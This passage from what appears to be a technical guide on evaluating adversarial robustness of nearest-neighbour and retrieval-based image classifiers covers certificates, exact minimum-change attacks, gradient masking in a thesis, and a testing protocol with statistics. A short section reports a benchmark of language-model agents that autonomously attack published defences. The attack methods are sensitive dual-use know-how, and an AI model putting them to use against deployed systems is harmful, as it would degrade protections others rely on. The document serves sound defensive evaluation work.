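| Second layer | 97.23% | 0.782 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 0.430 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Most compressed layer | 97.52% | 0.391 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

The best certificates are those computed directly on the pixels, without an encoder. The encoder raised clean accuracy by up to 0.7 points but reduced the certified radius at every layer. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 can't increase distances, and this one shrank them, which brought references of other classes closer to the image.

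These guarantees are real, but they may not require references. Sitawarin and Wagner compare their results with Lipschitz-margin training, which certifies an ordinary classifier without references. That classifier had a mean certified radius of 1.02 at about 95% accuracy, a slightly larger radius and slightly lower accuracy than theirs.

An attack on the first-layer version needed a mean change of 1.82 to fool it, about twice the mean certified radius of 0.86. The mean of the smallest successful changes therefore lies between these two values. The gap comes partly from the loose bound and partly from the attack not finding the smallest change.

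### Attacks that find the exact minimum

When a classifier gives an input the label of its single nearest reference in pixel space, an attacker can find the smallest adversarial change exactly. The points closest to a given reference form a flat-sided region called its Voronoi cell. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) finds the closest point to the input in each cell that has a different label, then keeps the closest of these. That point is an adversarial example, and the search proves that no smaller one exists.

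Their method solves a separate optimisation problem for each cell, without building the whole Voronoi diagram. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019), building the diagram for n points in d dimensions takes time that grows as n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the exponent would be 392.

Voting makes the exact search much harder, because every possible set of k neighbours may have its own region. With 2,000 references and k = 5, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ such sets. Yang and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate search that covers only the regions around nearby references of other classes. Sitawarin and Wagner later compared this approximate search with their own gradient attacks on images of threes and fives, using 2,000 references. Each entry gives the mean ℓ2 change and the approximate running time.

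| k | Approximate region search | 2019 gradient attack | 2020 gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 (2 hours) | 3.434 (1 minute) | 2.748 (5 minutes) |
| 3 | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 2.967 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | 3.247 (44 hours) | 3.976 (1 minute) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

For k = 1, the exact search took 30 hours and also gave 2.475. The 2019 attack had therefore overestimated this classifier's robustness by 39%. At k = 3 and k = 5, the newer gradient attack found smaller values than the region search, so the region search had missed the minimum. Nobody knows how much smaller than 3.091 the true value at k = 5 is.

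GeoAdEx, which Sitawarin and colleagues published in 2021, searches outwards from the input through neighbouring cells until it reaches one with a different label. It uses approximations for larger values of k, and a result that relies on them is again only an upper bound.

None of these searches works directly on a neural network's embeddings. A cell has flat sides in the embedding space, but the set of images that the network maps into that cell can have any shape. For a system with a neural encoder, the defender therefore has to use a Lipschitz bound or some other bound on how far the embedding can move.

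### How many neighbours a robust vote needs

Adding references doesn't necessarily make a vote robust. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied two-class problems as the number of references n grows. If k, the number of neighbours that vote, stays fixed, the distance to the nearest label change shrinks to zero in regions where the same kind of input can have either label.

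Suppose that 10% of the references in a region have the minority label and k is 3. The probability that all three neighbours in a group have that label is 0.001, so if the region contains 10,000 separate groups, about ten of them will have only minority labels. An attacker can move the input towards the closest one. Adding references creates more of these groups and brings them closer together.

Clean accuracy can be high despite this problem. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of R, the accuracy of a single-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches 1 − 2R(1 − R) as the number of references grows. With R = 0.1 that is 82%, even though the distance needed to change the label approaches zero.

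Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the vote becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(d · n · log n). For MNIST, with n = 60,000 references and d = 784 dimensions, this expression is about 22,700, ignoring the constant factor. Each digit has only about 6,000 images, so a k that large is useless in practice. They leave open whether k has to grow that fast.

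The result is less discouraging where labels are certain, because *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) shows that a single nearest neighbour is robust in that setting. Most photographs have a clear label, but an encoder may place photographs of different classes close together, and the vote then has the same problem in the embedding space.

### Removing conflicting references

Removing references that lie too close to another class can increase the certified radius. Suppose class-A references are at 0, 1 and 4.6 on a line, and class-B references are at 4, 5 and 6. An input at 5.1 gets label B with a certified radius of only 0.2, because of the stray A reference at 4.6. Without that reference, the nearest A reference is 4.1 away and the radius rises to 2.

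In what Yang and colleagues call adversarial pruning, the defender chooses a radius r and removes as few references as possible so that the remaining references with different labels are at least 2r apart. If an input lies within a distance t of a remaining reference of its class, every remaining reference of another class is at least 2r − t away, which gives a certified radius of at least r − t. With an encoder, the defender also has to divide this radius by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, L.

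Yang and colleagues look for the smallest set of references they can remove so that no conflicting pair remains. With two classes, a fast algorithm finds this set exactly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many references as necessary.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had rejected this simple approach because the largest separated subset can change a lot when the data change slightly. Their algorithm first keeps each reference whose own label agrees with the reliable labels of all references within r, then adds as many others as the separation allows. In their experiments, a reference's label counts as reliable only if over 95% of its neighbours agree with it, and with 2,000 references their formula gives about 157 neighbours. Yang and colleagues defend the simpler rule as an approximation to the classifier that maximises robust accuracy.

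Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested their version against attackers who had the pruned reference set. On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and on predicting the age of shellfish from seven measurements, it did better than both an unpruned nearest neighbour and one with adversarial examples added to its references. On images of ones and sevens, with 1,000 references per digit, it did slightly worse under small perturbations and better under large ones. Pruning seems to work best when there are many references relative to the number of dimensions, which is rarely true of images.

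Pruning can also remove correct references. If the A reference at 4.6 really belonged to its class, similar inputs will now get label B, and that wrong label will come with a certificate.

### The TU Delft memory classifier

In the TU Delft master's thesis *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, Braakman (2025) claims high robustness on photographs without any secrecy. The thesis reports 80.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 64.7% under PGD. The method uses one or two stored images per class and a DINOv2 encoder without adversarial training.

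The system compares the input's embedding e with every stored embedding eᵢ. With sᵢ as their cosine similarity, it computes

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

ê = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ

and passes (1 − α)e + αê to a trained classifier. At α = 0 the system ignores the memory, and at α = 1 the classifier sees only stored embeddings. The temperature τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate.

The threat model is strong because the attacker has all the weights and can read the memory, though not change it. The search is deterministic, so this is a known-draw attacker. Gradients pass through the memory because every stored image has a smooth weight, a design Braakman chose so that white-box attacks could use those gradients. The PGD attack used 50 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images.

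Braakman's abstract gives 80.1%, but the thesis's results table lists that as the clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and gives 79.0% for ImageNet. The main experiments allowed up to 50,000 stored images, or 50 per ImageNet class. The claim about one or two per class comes from a separate experiment, where accuracy under PGD stopped rising after about 2,000 images.

The next table compares PGD with the gradient-free Square attack, which had 5,000 queries per image and ran on 250 images. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

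| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean, α = 1 | PGD, α = 0.99 | PGD, α = 1 | Square, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 79.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 80.1% | 2.3% | 74.7% | 38.0% |
| GTSRB, 16/255 | 90.7% | not given | 61.1% | 28.0% |

#### Signs that the attacks failed

On CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, Square, which could only send queries, did far more damage than PGD, which had every weight and every stored image. PGD must therefore have missed many adversarial examples within its budget, which is the usual symptom of gradient masking. Braakman's suggestion that small images make Square's random search easier doesn't explain why PGD missed the examples that Square found. On ImageNet the difference is only 5.5 points, which could be due to chance with 250 images.

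The Carlini-Wagner results are another warning sign. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of its changes, yet accuracy stayed at 79.9% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as on clean images, and at 77.4% on ImageNet.

The jump between α = 0.99 and α = 1 is also suspicious. At 0.99, only 1% of the classifier's input comes directly from the submitted image, but PGD still reduces ImageNet accuracy to zero. Either the classifier is extremely sensitive to that 1%, or the 1% gives PGD a usable gradient and the resulting change to the image also makes the memory return the wrong images. A tester could find out which by running PGD at α = 0.99 and submitting the resulting images to the system with α = 1.

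A low temperature could explain why the gradient disappears. If the two closest stored images have similarities of 0.80 and 0.79, the second has about 1/22,000 of the first one's weight at τ = 0.001. At τ = 0.00001 the ratio is e^(−1000), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. PGD can use a tiny gradient but not a zero one. Braakman found that accuracy under PGD fell to zero at higher temperatures, and suggested that a low temperature prevents the perturbation from changing the weights. Testers could separate this explanation from rounding by computing gradients at a higher temperature and testing the resulting perturbation at the original one.

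Sitawarin and Wagner had run into a similar problem on MNIST. A neighbour vote on a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks seemed very robust until they tried an attack that uses only the predicted labels. That attack found changes with a mean ℓ2 length of about 2.0, much smaller than the changes their gradient attack had found.

Braakman's main tests did not include AutoAttack or an attack that pulls the embedding towards a stored image of a wrong class. In the thesis, Braakman encourages others to attack the retrieval step and leaves formal guarantees as an open question.

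#### What a proof would require

At a very low temperature, the memory acts as a single nearest neighbour, so the certificate applies in principle. The embeddings have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and (b − a)/(2L) can't exceed 1/L. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 allows an ℓ2 change of about 24.3. To cover that change, the certificate would need L below about 0.04, even in the best case. Nothing suggests that an ordinary DINOv2 encoder is that insensitive, since plain PGD reduces its accuracy to zero when the memory isn't used.

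The 64.7% is therefore an upper bound from an attack that seems to have worked badly. The references may add some robustness on ImageNet, since accuracy under Square was 59.2% with the memory and 3.6% without it. But Square isn't designed to attack a neighbour search, and a white-box attack with a useful gradient could lower accuracy much further.

### How much the encoder contributes

A reference-based system can be robust simply because its encoder would be just as robust without references. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and Wagner directly compared a small network with and without a vote among 75 neighbours. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

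| Network | Alone | With the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 49.24% | 63.70% |

Adversarial training accounts for 49 points before the system uses any references. The vote appears to add another 14.5 points on the hardened network, but it adds nothing on the ordinary one. With the same attacks, the mean change needed to fool the hardened network rose from 1.24 to 2.30, an 85% increase.

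The gain from the vote is less certain. The tests used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the networks and a version of the 2019 gradient attack on the votes, and the exact search later showed how much that kind of gradient attack can overestimate the change needed to fool a model. On MNIST, the vote seemed to increase the change needed to fool a hardened network from 2.91 to 3.04. A year later, with a better attack, Sitawarin and Wagner found that a similar single-layer vote made a hardened network easier to fool. The two experiments differ in k and in their training settings, but the stronger attack alone cut the estimate for the later vote from 2.93 to 2.30. The gain on CIFAR-10 still needs to be tested with the stronger attack.

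Sitawarin and Wagner also measured how strongly small pixel changes affect the embedding near ordinary test images. On MNIST, the average stretching factor was 26.2 for an ordinary network and 1.8 after adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. These are local averages, so they can't replace L in the certificate, but they help explain why a neighbour search works much better on an adversarially trained encoder.

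Comparing encoders can mislead when the attack is weak. On traffic signs, Braakman found 61.1% accuracy under PGD with DINOv2 and 31.5% with ResNet-50, and suggested that DINOv2 did better because it is a more robust encoder. Under Square at the same budget, accuracy was 28.0% with DINOv2 and 27.2% with ResNet-50, so DINOv2's apparent advantage shrank to 0.8 percentage points.

References can help without an encoder, at least on simple images. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 tests, a vote among the five nearest neighbours on raw MNIST pixels was harder to fool than an ordinary network, but easier to fool than an adversarially trained network that used no references.

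To compare the two contributions without relying on attacks, a tester could use one encoder with a known Lipschitz constant. A standard classifier on top of it has a certified radius of m/(√2 · L), where m is the gap between its two highest class scores and L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores. The nearest-neighbour certificate gives a second radius for the same images. The comparison wouldn't be exact, because both radii are lower bounds and one may be looser than the other, but both would hold even if the attacker had every reference.

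## Writing the evaluation protocol and reading its results

Few reference-based defences have a certificate large enough to be useful, so most testers have to estimate robustness by attacking the system. Many published attacks gave misleading figures because they used the references badly, stopped too early or targeted a different model. A tester can catch most of these mistakes by setting the procedure before seeing any results.

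Carlini and colleagues published the standard checklist for testing adversarial defences in 2019 and warned that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on it. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues extended the checklist in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* to cover defences that run an optimisation on each input at prediction time. They retested nine of these defences and measured lower robust accuracy for each than its original paper had reported. Five of the nine used an already robust base model, and none of those five improved on it.

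### Describing the references and fixing the test

The tester first describes the reference pool, the selection rule and the draw in enough detail for someone else to reproduce a single prediction. The description of the pool includes the source of the images, the number per class and whether outsiders can download them. For a retrieval system, the tester also reports the embedding network, the number of neighbours and whether the search is exact. For a system that samples references, the tester reports the distribution, when the system draws, whether images in a batch share a draw and how the system seeds its random numbers.

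A vague description can leave it unclear which defence is being tested. Mao and colleagues proposed one of the nine defences in 2021. It compares each input with a set of additional images while trying to remove the perturbation. Croce and colleagues found the paper unclear about where these images came from, and the released code took them from the same batch of attacked images as the input. With that code, images computed against the base model left accuracy at 63.9%, compared with 59.4% for the base model. A direct attack on the defence then reduced it to 58.4%. Croce and colleagues also wrote a version that kept the additional images separate and hidden from the attacker. This version did no better than the base model, even against images computed without regard to the defence.

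Next, the tester chooses the test images at random, fixes the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge of the weights, and keeps all of these the same for every run. The base model needs the same training as the defended one, but without the references. The results should include both models' clean accuracy, because a defence can gain a few points under attack and lose more on ordinary images. They should also include the time per prediction, which for the nine defences was between 2 and 518 times that of the base model.

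### Running the attacks

The tester should first run the strongest direct attack available on the base model, then the known-draw attack on the defended system, before any test in which the attacker knows less. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing a defence's randomness to a single value at first, because an attack that fails even then is probably not working. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can bring the randomness back gradually. The same order suits references, because a tester who can't break a known draw has little reason to trust an attack on a hidden one.

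| Attacker | References used to compute the change | References used to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Known draw | The exact draw | The same draw |
| Known pool | Neighbours or repeated draws from the real pool | New draws, if the system samples |
| Substitute pool | The attacker's own images | The defender's references |
| Method-aware | None | The defender's references |

Each level needs its own adaptive attack. For example, a method-aware attacker can push the embedding as far as possible from its starting point without needing any reference images. The tester should run several attacks at each level, because one loss or search method can fail badly on a system where another works.

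The results then have to be combined image by image. If c is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, robust accuracy over n images is

A = (1/n) Σₓ minₐ c(a(x))

where a ranges over all the attacks available at that level. An image counts as robust only if it withstands every one of them. This gives a lower and more accurate figure than averaging each attack's results over the images and reporting the lowest average.

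AutoAttack combines its results in this way. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third is FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is Square. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the attacks separately left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of images correctly classified, and together they left 29.35%. The classifier's designers had reported 58.6%, close to the result of the first attack alone.

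An attacker with more knowledge can also run every attack from the levels below, so those attacks belong in the minimum too.

When references are drawn at random, keeping the worst result from several attacks can overstate how often a single submission is mislabelled. Suppose a perturbation has no effect, and the system mislabels the image on 5% of draws anyway. A tester who runs ten such attacks, scores each on one new draw and keeps the worst result will record a failure 40% of the time. That is the failure rate for repeated submission, a different threat that should be reported separately. To measure a single submission by a known-pool attacker, the tester scores all the candidate perturbations on one set of draws, picks the one that causes the most errors on that image, and then measures it on new draws. For a known-draw attacker, the tester takes the worst result across the perturbations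 for each draw, then averages over the draws.

### Checking that the attacks worked

Accuracy should not rise as the attacker learns more. The tester has to check this before combining the attacks, because including the weaker attackers' images in the minimum hides any violation. An example is AID-purifier, another of the nine defences, whose designers' adaptive attack did no more damage than images computed against the base model. Those images left the defence with 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues reduced it to 43.8% by attacking the complete defence. The base model scored 49.3%, so the defence, which had appeared to raise accuracy by almost 7 points, actually lowered it by more than 5.

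Adding attack steps and restarts should eventually stop lowering accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, and trying at least ten random starting points. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, they expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although a few defences have required a million. If accuracy is still falling when the tester runs out of computing time, the tester should state this alongside the published figure. The ten-step attacks on web-scale retrieval would need this check before anyone relied on their results.

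Averaging over more draws should also eventually stop lowering accuracy. A tester could plot accuracy at 1, 5, 20 and 80 draws per step. If accuracy is still falling at 80, the known-pool figure is too high, and some of the gain attributed to the hidden draw is due to a noisy gradient. Twenty draws may be far too few. Against a defence that adds random noise and then removes it, Croce and colleagues averaged 200 gradients at each of ten steps and used exact gradients where the original test had used an approximation. Accuracy fell to 33.7%, from the 69.71% that the designers had reported.

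When the defence retrieves neighbours, the attack should repeat the search as the image changes. The tester can compare the neighbours used in the attack's last step with those the defence retrieves for the finished image. If only 10 of 50 match, the attack's final steps mostly targeted references that the defence does not use. Repeating the search every few steps may be enough, but the tester should confirm on a small sample that searching at every step does no better.

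An oblivious attack, which transfers images from the base model, should do less damage than an adaptive attack. This check can go wrong because accuracy under an oblivious attack is especially easy to inflate. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or the model already misclassifies it, so with a robust base model, more than half of the transferred images may be clean. Croce and colleagues found this problem in tests of the SODEF defence. The base model had a robust accuracy of 53.9%, and SODEF scored 60.9% on the images AutoAttack returned, an apparent gain of 7 points. When they instead transferred the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not these had fooled the base model, SODEF scored 52.2%.

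Query-based attacks should also do worse than gradient attacks, because they use less information. Carlini and colleagues advise checking individual images, since averages can hide cases where only the query attack succeeds. At least one of the query attacks should use labels alone, because a defence can distort the confidence scores that the others need. For one defence that increases the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, the designers reported 79.2% accuracy. RayS, a label-only attack, reduced the accuracy of both the defence and the base model to 66.6% with 10,000 queries. Randomly drawn references can also disrupt query attacks, so the tester should fix the draw for this check.

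A new attack should first be tested on a system that it ought to break. For defences that use reference images, a single-nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels is convenient because an exact search can find the smallest change that fools it. If the attack often needs a much larger change than that, the tester should fix the attack before using it on a system with an encoder.

### AutoAttack and random references

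AutoAttack's standard version is for models that return the same output every time, so Croce and Hein changed it for their tests of randomised models. They averaged 20 gradients at each PGD step and made Square accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 predictions. They left out FAB because it produces images so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack. They then classified each candidate image five times and kept the one the model misclassified most often.

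The public software's option for randomised models, "rand", runs only the two PGD attacks, with 20 gradients per step. Liu, Liu and colleagues report in *AutoAttackFix* that the software also uses a single prediction to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Their modified version makes 20 predictions for each candidate and keeps the candidate with the lowest accuracy.

Judging each candidate image by a single prediction can cause the software to keep the wrong one. Suppose the first candidate fools the system on 30% of draws and the second on 80%, and the software keeps the first one that succeeds once. It has a 30% chance of keeping the weaker candidate. If both fail their single trial, it returns the clean image. Overall, the returned image will fool the system on a new draw only 54% of the time, although the attacker had a candidate that works 80% of the time.

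In the accompanying paper, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the modification lowered measured accuracy by up to 10 points, to about the same level as 20-step PGD with ten averaged gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) had already found a related weakness. Against classifiers that transform their input at random, AutoAttack's standard version with ten averaged gradients was much less effective than an ordinary PGD-style attack with averaging. Croce and Hein had concluded that AutoAttack suits randomised defences. It improved on every published figure in their test, but those figures came from weak attacks and were easy to beat.

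A tester can therefore include AutoAttack but should not rely on it alone. For random references, the report should state which version of AutoAttack the tester used, how many draws it averaged over and how many predictions were used to judge each success. The tester should also score the chosen images on new draws. If the tester uses the same 20 predictions to select an image and to measure accuracy on it, the attack looks stronger than it is, because the image was selected partly on draws that happened to favour the attack.

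### Reading a series of results

Here is an invented series for a defence that draws its references at random from a private pool.

| Test | Robust accuracy | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct attack | 50% | |
| Known draw | 51% | 1 point |
| Known pool | 57% | 6 points |
| Substitute pool | 59% | 2 points |
| Method known, no reference data | 62% | 3 points |
| Oblivious attack | 70% | 8 points |

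The defence gains 12 points over its base model against an attacker who has no reference data, but only 1 point against an attacker with full knowledge. Of the 11-point difference, 6 points come from hiding which references are drawn, 2 from hiding the exact pool, and 3 from denying the attacker any similar images.

The series also implies that if the pool became public, an attacker who previously had no images could reduce accuracy from 62% to 57%. The remaining protection depends on the draw being unpredictable, and reusing a random seed could reduce accuracy to 51%. A defender with a limited security budget should therefore secure the random number generator first. Keeping the pool secret protects at most 5 points of accuracy, and 3 of those are lost once the attacker has collected similar photographs.

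The oblivious figure of 70% is not evidence that the classifier is harder to fool or that secrecy helps, because the attacker targeted the base model.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

The surviving gain of 1 point may be too small for the test to detect. If a share p of n randomly chosen images withstands the attack, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either way with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000. Comparing two separate samples is less precise because both results vary. For accuracies of 51% and 50%, each measured on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the interval for the difference is about 4.4 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5.

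A paired comparison uses the same images for both models and looks only at those where the results differ. Let b be the number of images that only the defended model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the base model gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Images that both models get right or both get wrong do not count towards b or c, which makes the comparison more precise when the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same images.

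| Only the defended model right | Only the base model right | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 1.0 point | −0.4 to 2.4 points |
| 12 | 2 | 1.0 point | 0.3 to 1.7 points |

In both rows, the accuracies are 51% and 50% on 1,000 images, but only the second row gives reasonable evidence of a gain. The formula is rough for counts as small as 12 and 2, so the tester can also calculate how often 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about 1.3% of the time. For the first row, the tester would need about 1,900 images to narrow the interval to 1 point either way.

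The 11-point gain from ignorance is much easier to establish. If the references are fixed and the known-draw result includes every weaker attack, any image that withstands the known-draw attacker also withstands the weaker ones. All the differences then go in the same direction, and the interval is about 2 points either way. With random draws, a few images may go the other way by chance, which widens the interval slightly.

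When a defence picks its references at random, its results vary with the draw as well as with the choice of test images. The tester should classify each attacked image with several draws, average the results for that image, and calculate the error over images, because 100 predictions for each of 50 images are still a test of only 50 images. Croce and colleagues give the accuracy of the noise-based defence as 33.7% ± 0.54, where the second number is the standard deviation over five repeated evaluations on the same 1,000 images. It therefore reflects only the defence's randomness. Choosing a different 1,000 images could shift the result by up to about 3 points.

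This also affects how to read the SODEF result. SODEF scored 52.2% on 1,000 images, against 53.9% for the base model, and Croce and colleagues do not give paired counts. The figures rule out the 7-point gain that the weaker transfer test suggested, but they are consistent with a small loss, no effect, or even a gain of 2 points.

None of these intervals covers the possibility that a better attack exists, however large the test set.

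### Releasing code and using automated attackers

Other researchers can look for a better attack only if they can run the defence. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers that had public code and covered varied defences. They could not get the vast majority working after a few hours' effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, and ended up with 46 papers. A usable release of a reference-based defence also needs to include the reference pool and the embeddings. If the pool is private, the developers can publish a comparable one along with the defence's results on it.

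Carlini, Rando and colleagues used the working code to build a benchmark that tests whether language models can attack defences on their own. The model is given a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images. One agent succeeded against 75% of 24 simplified defences from a self-study course but only 13% of 51 research implementations. Another succeeded against 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the research implementations. These scores are for models from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

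An automated attacker could be easy to add to the protocol, since the tester can check any images it produces by running the defence on them. The tester should give it the same knowledge as the human-designed attacks at that level, and block its access to the reference files when the attacker is supposed to lack them. If it fails, untidy code may be the reason, given the gap between 75% and 13%.

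### Which figure should be the headline

Researchers disagree about whether to lead with the worst case or with the attacker the defender expects. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) considers only white-box attacks, because they are the hardest to defend against. A worst-case figure remains valid after a leak, but it can be too pessimistic. If a server draws references only after receiving an image, no outsider can mount a known-draw attack, and a headline figure of 51% would understate the protection by 6 points.

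Carlini and colleagues say in their 2019 guidance that the purpose of the research should determine the test, so a spam detector whose attackers can't reach the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. For the car, the worst case matters even if nobody is attacking. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas a deliberate search might find it. But they also insist that, whatever the purpose, the tester should assume an attacker who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. A defender may therefore assume, with reasons, that the attacker's knowledge is limited, but not that the attacker will use that knowledge poorly.

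What counts as the worst case isn't settled. Croce and colleagues give their attacker all the weights, and the additional images where these are fixed, but not the state of the random number generator. By that standard, the worst case in the invented series is 57%, and the known-draw test is a diagnostic.

Other papers use "white-box" to describe a weaker attacker. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) presents a defence for models that answer questions about images. The defence rephrases the question several ways and combines the answers. The paper assumes a white-box attacker to test the defence "under the most challenging conditions", but its diagram of the threat model shows the attacker altering the image for the original question, before any rephrasing. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a change that works across many phrasings.

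The most informative headline would be "57% if the attacker knows the pool, 51% if the attacker also knows the draw, 50% for the base model without references." Only the 51% bears on whether the references make the classifier itself harder to fool. Somebody deciding whether to install the system could reasonably plan around 57% if the draw is unpredictable and attackers can't keep resubmitting images. Relying on the 59% or 62% would also require an argument that outsiders can't get the pool.

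### A reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Pool | Source, images per class, public or private, plan for replacing it after a leak |
| Draw | Retrieval or sampling rule, when the system draws, batch sharing, seeding |
| Other knowledge | Weights and outputs available to the attacker, number of submissions allowed |
| Test | Dataset, number of images and how the tester chose them, norm, budget |
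| Base model | Training, clean accuracy, robust accuracy under direct attack |
| Defended model | Clean accuracy, false-alarm rate if it rejects inputs, time per prediction |
| Series | Accuracy for known draw, known pool, substitute pool and no reference data, with any oblivious result listed separately |
| Gains | Points that survive full knowledge and points that depend on ignorance, each with a paired 95% interval |
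| Attacks | Losses, steps, restarts, draws per step, how often the attack repeats the neighbour search |
| Checks | Every check and its result, including failures that the tester could not explain |
| Release | Code, weights, the pool or a public stand-in, one command that classifies an image |
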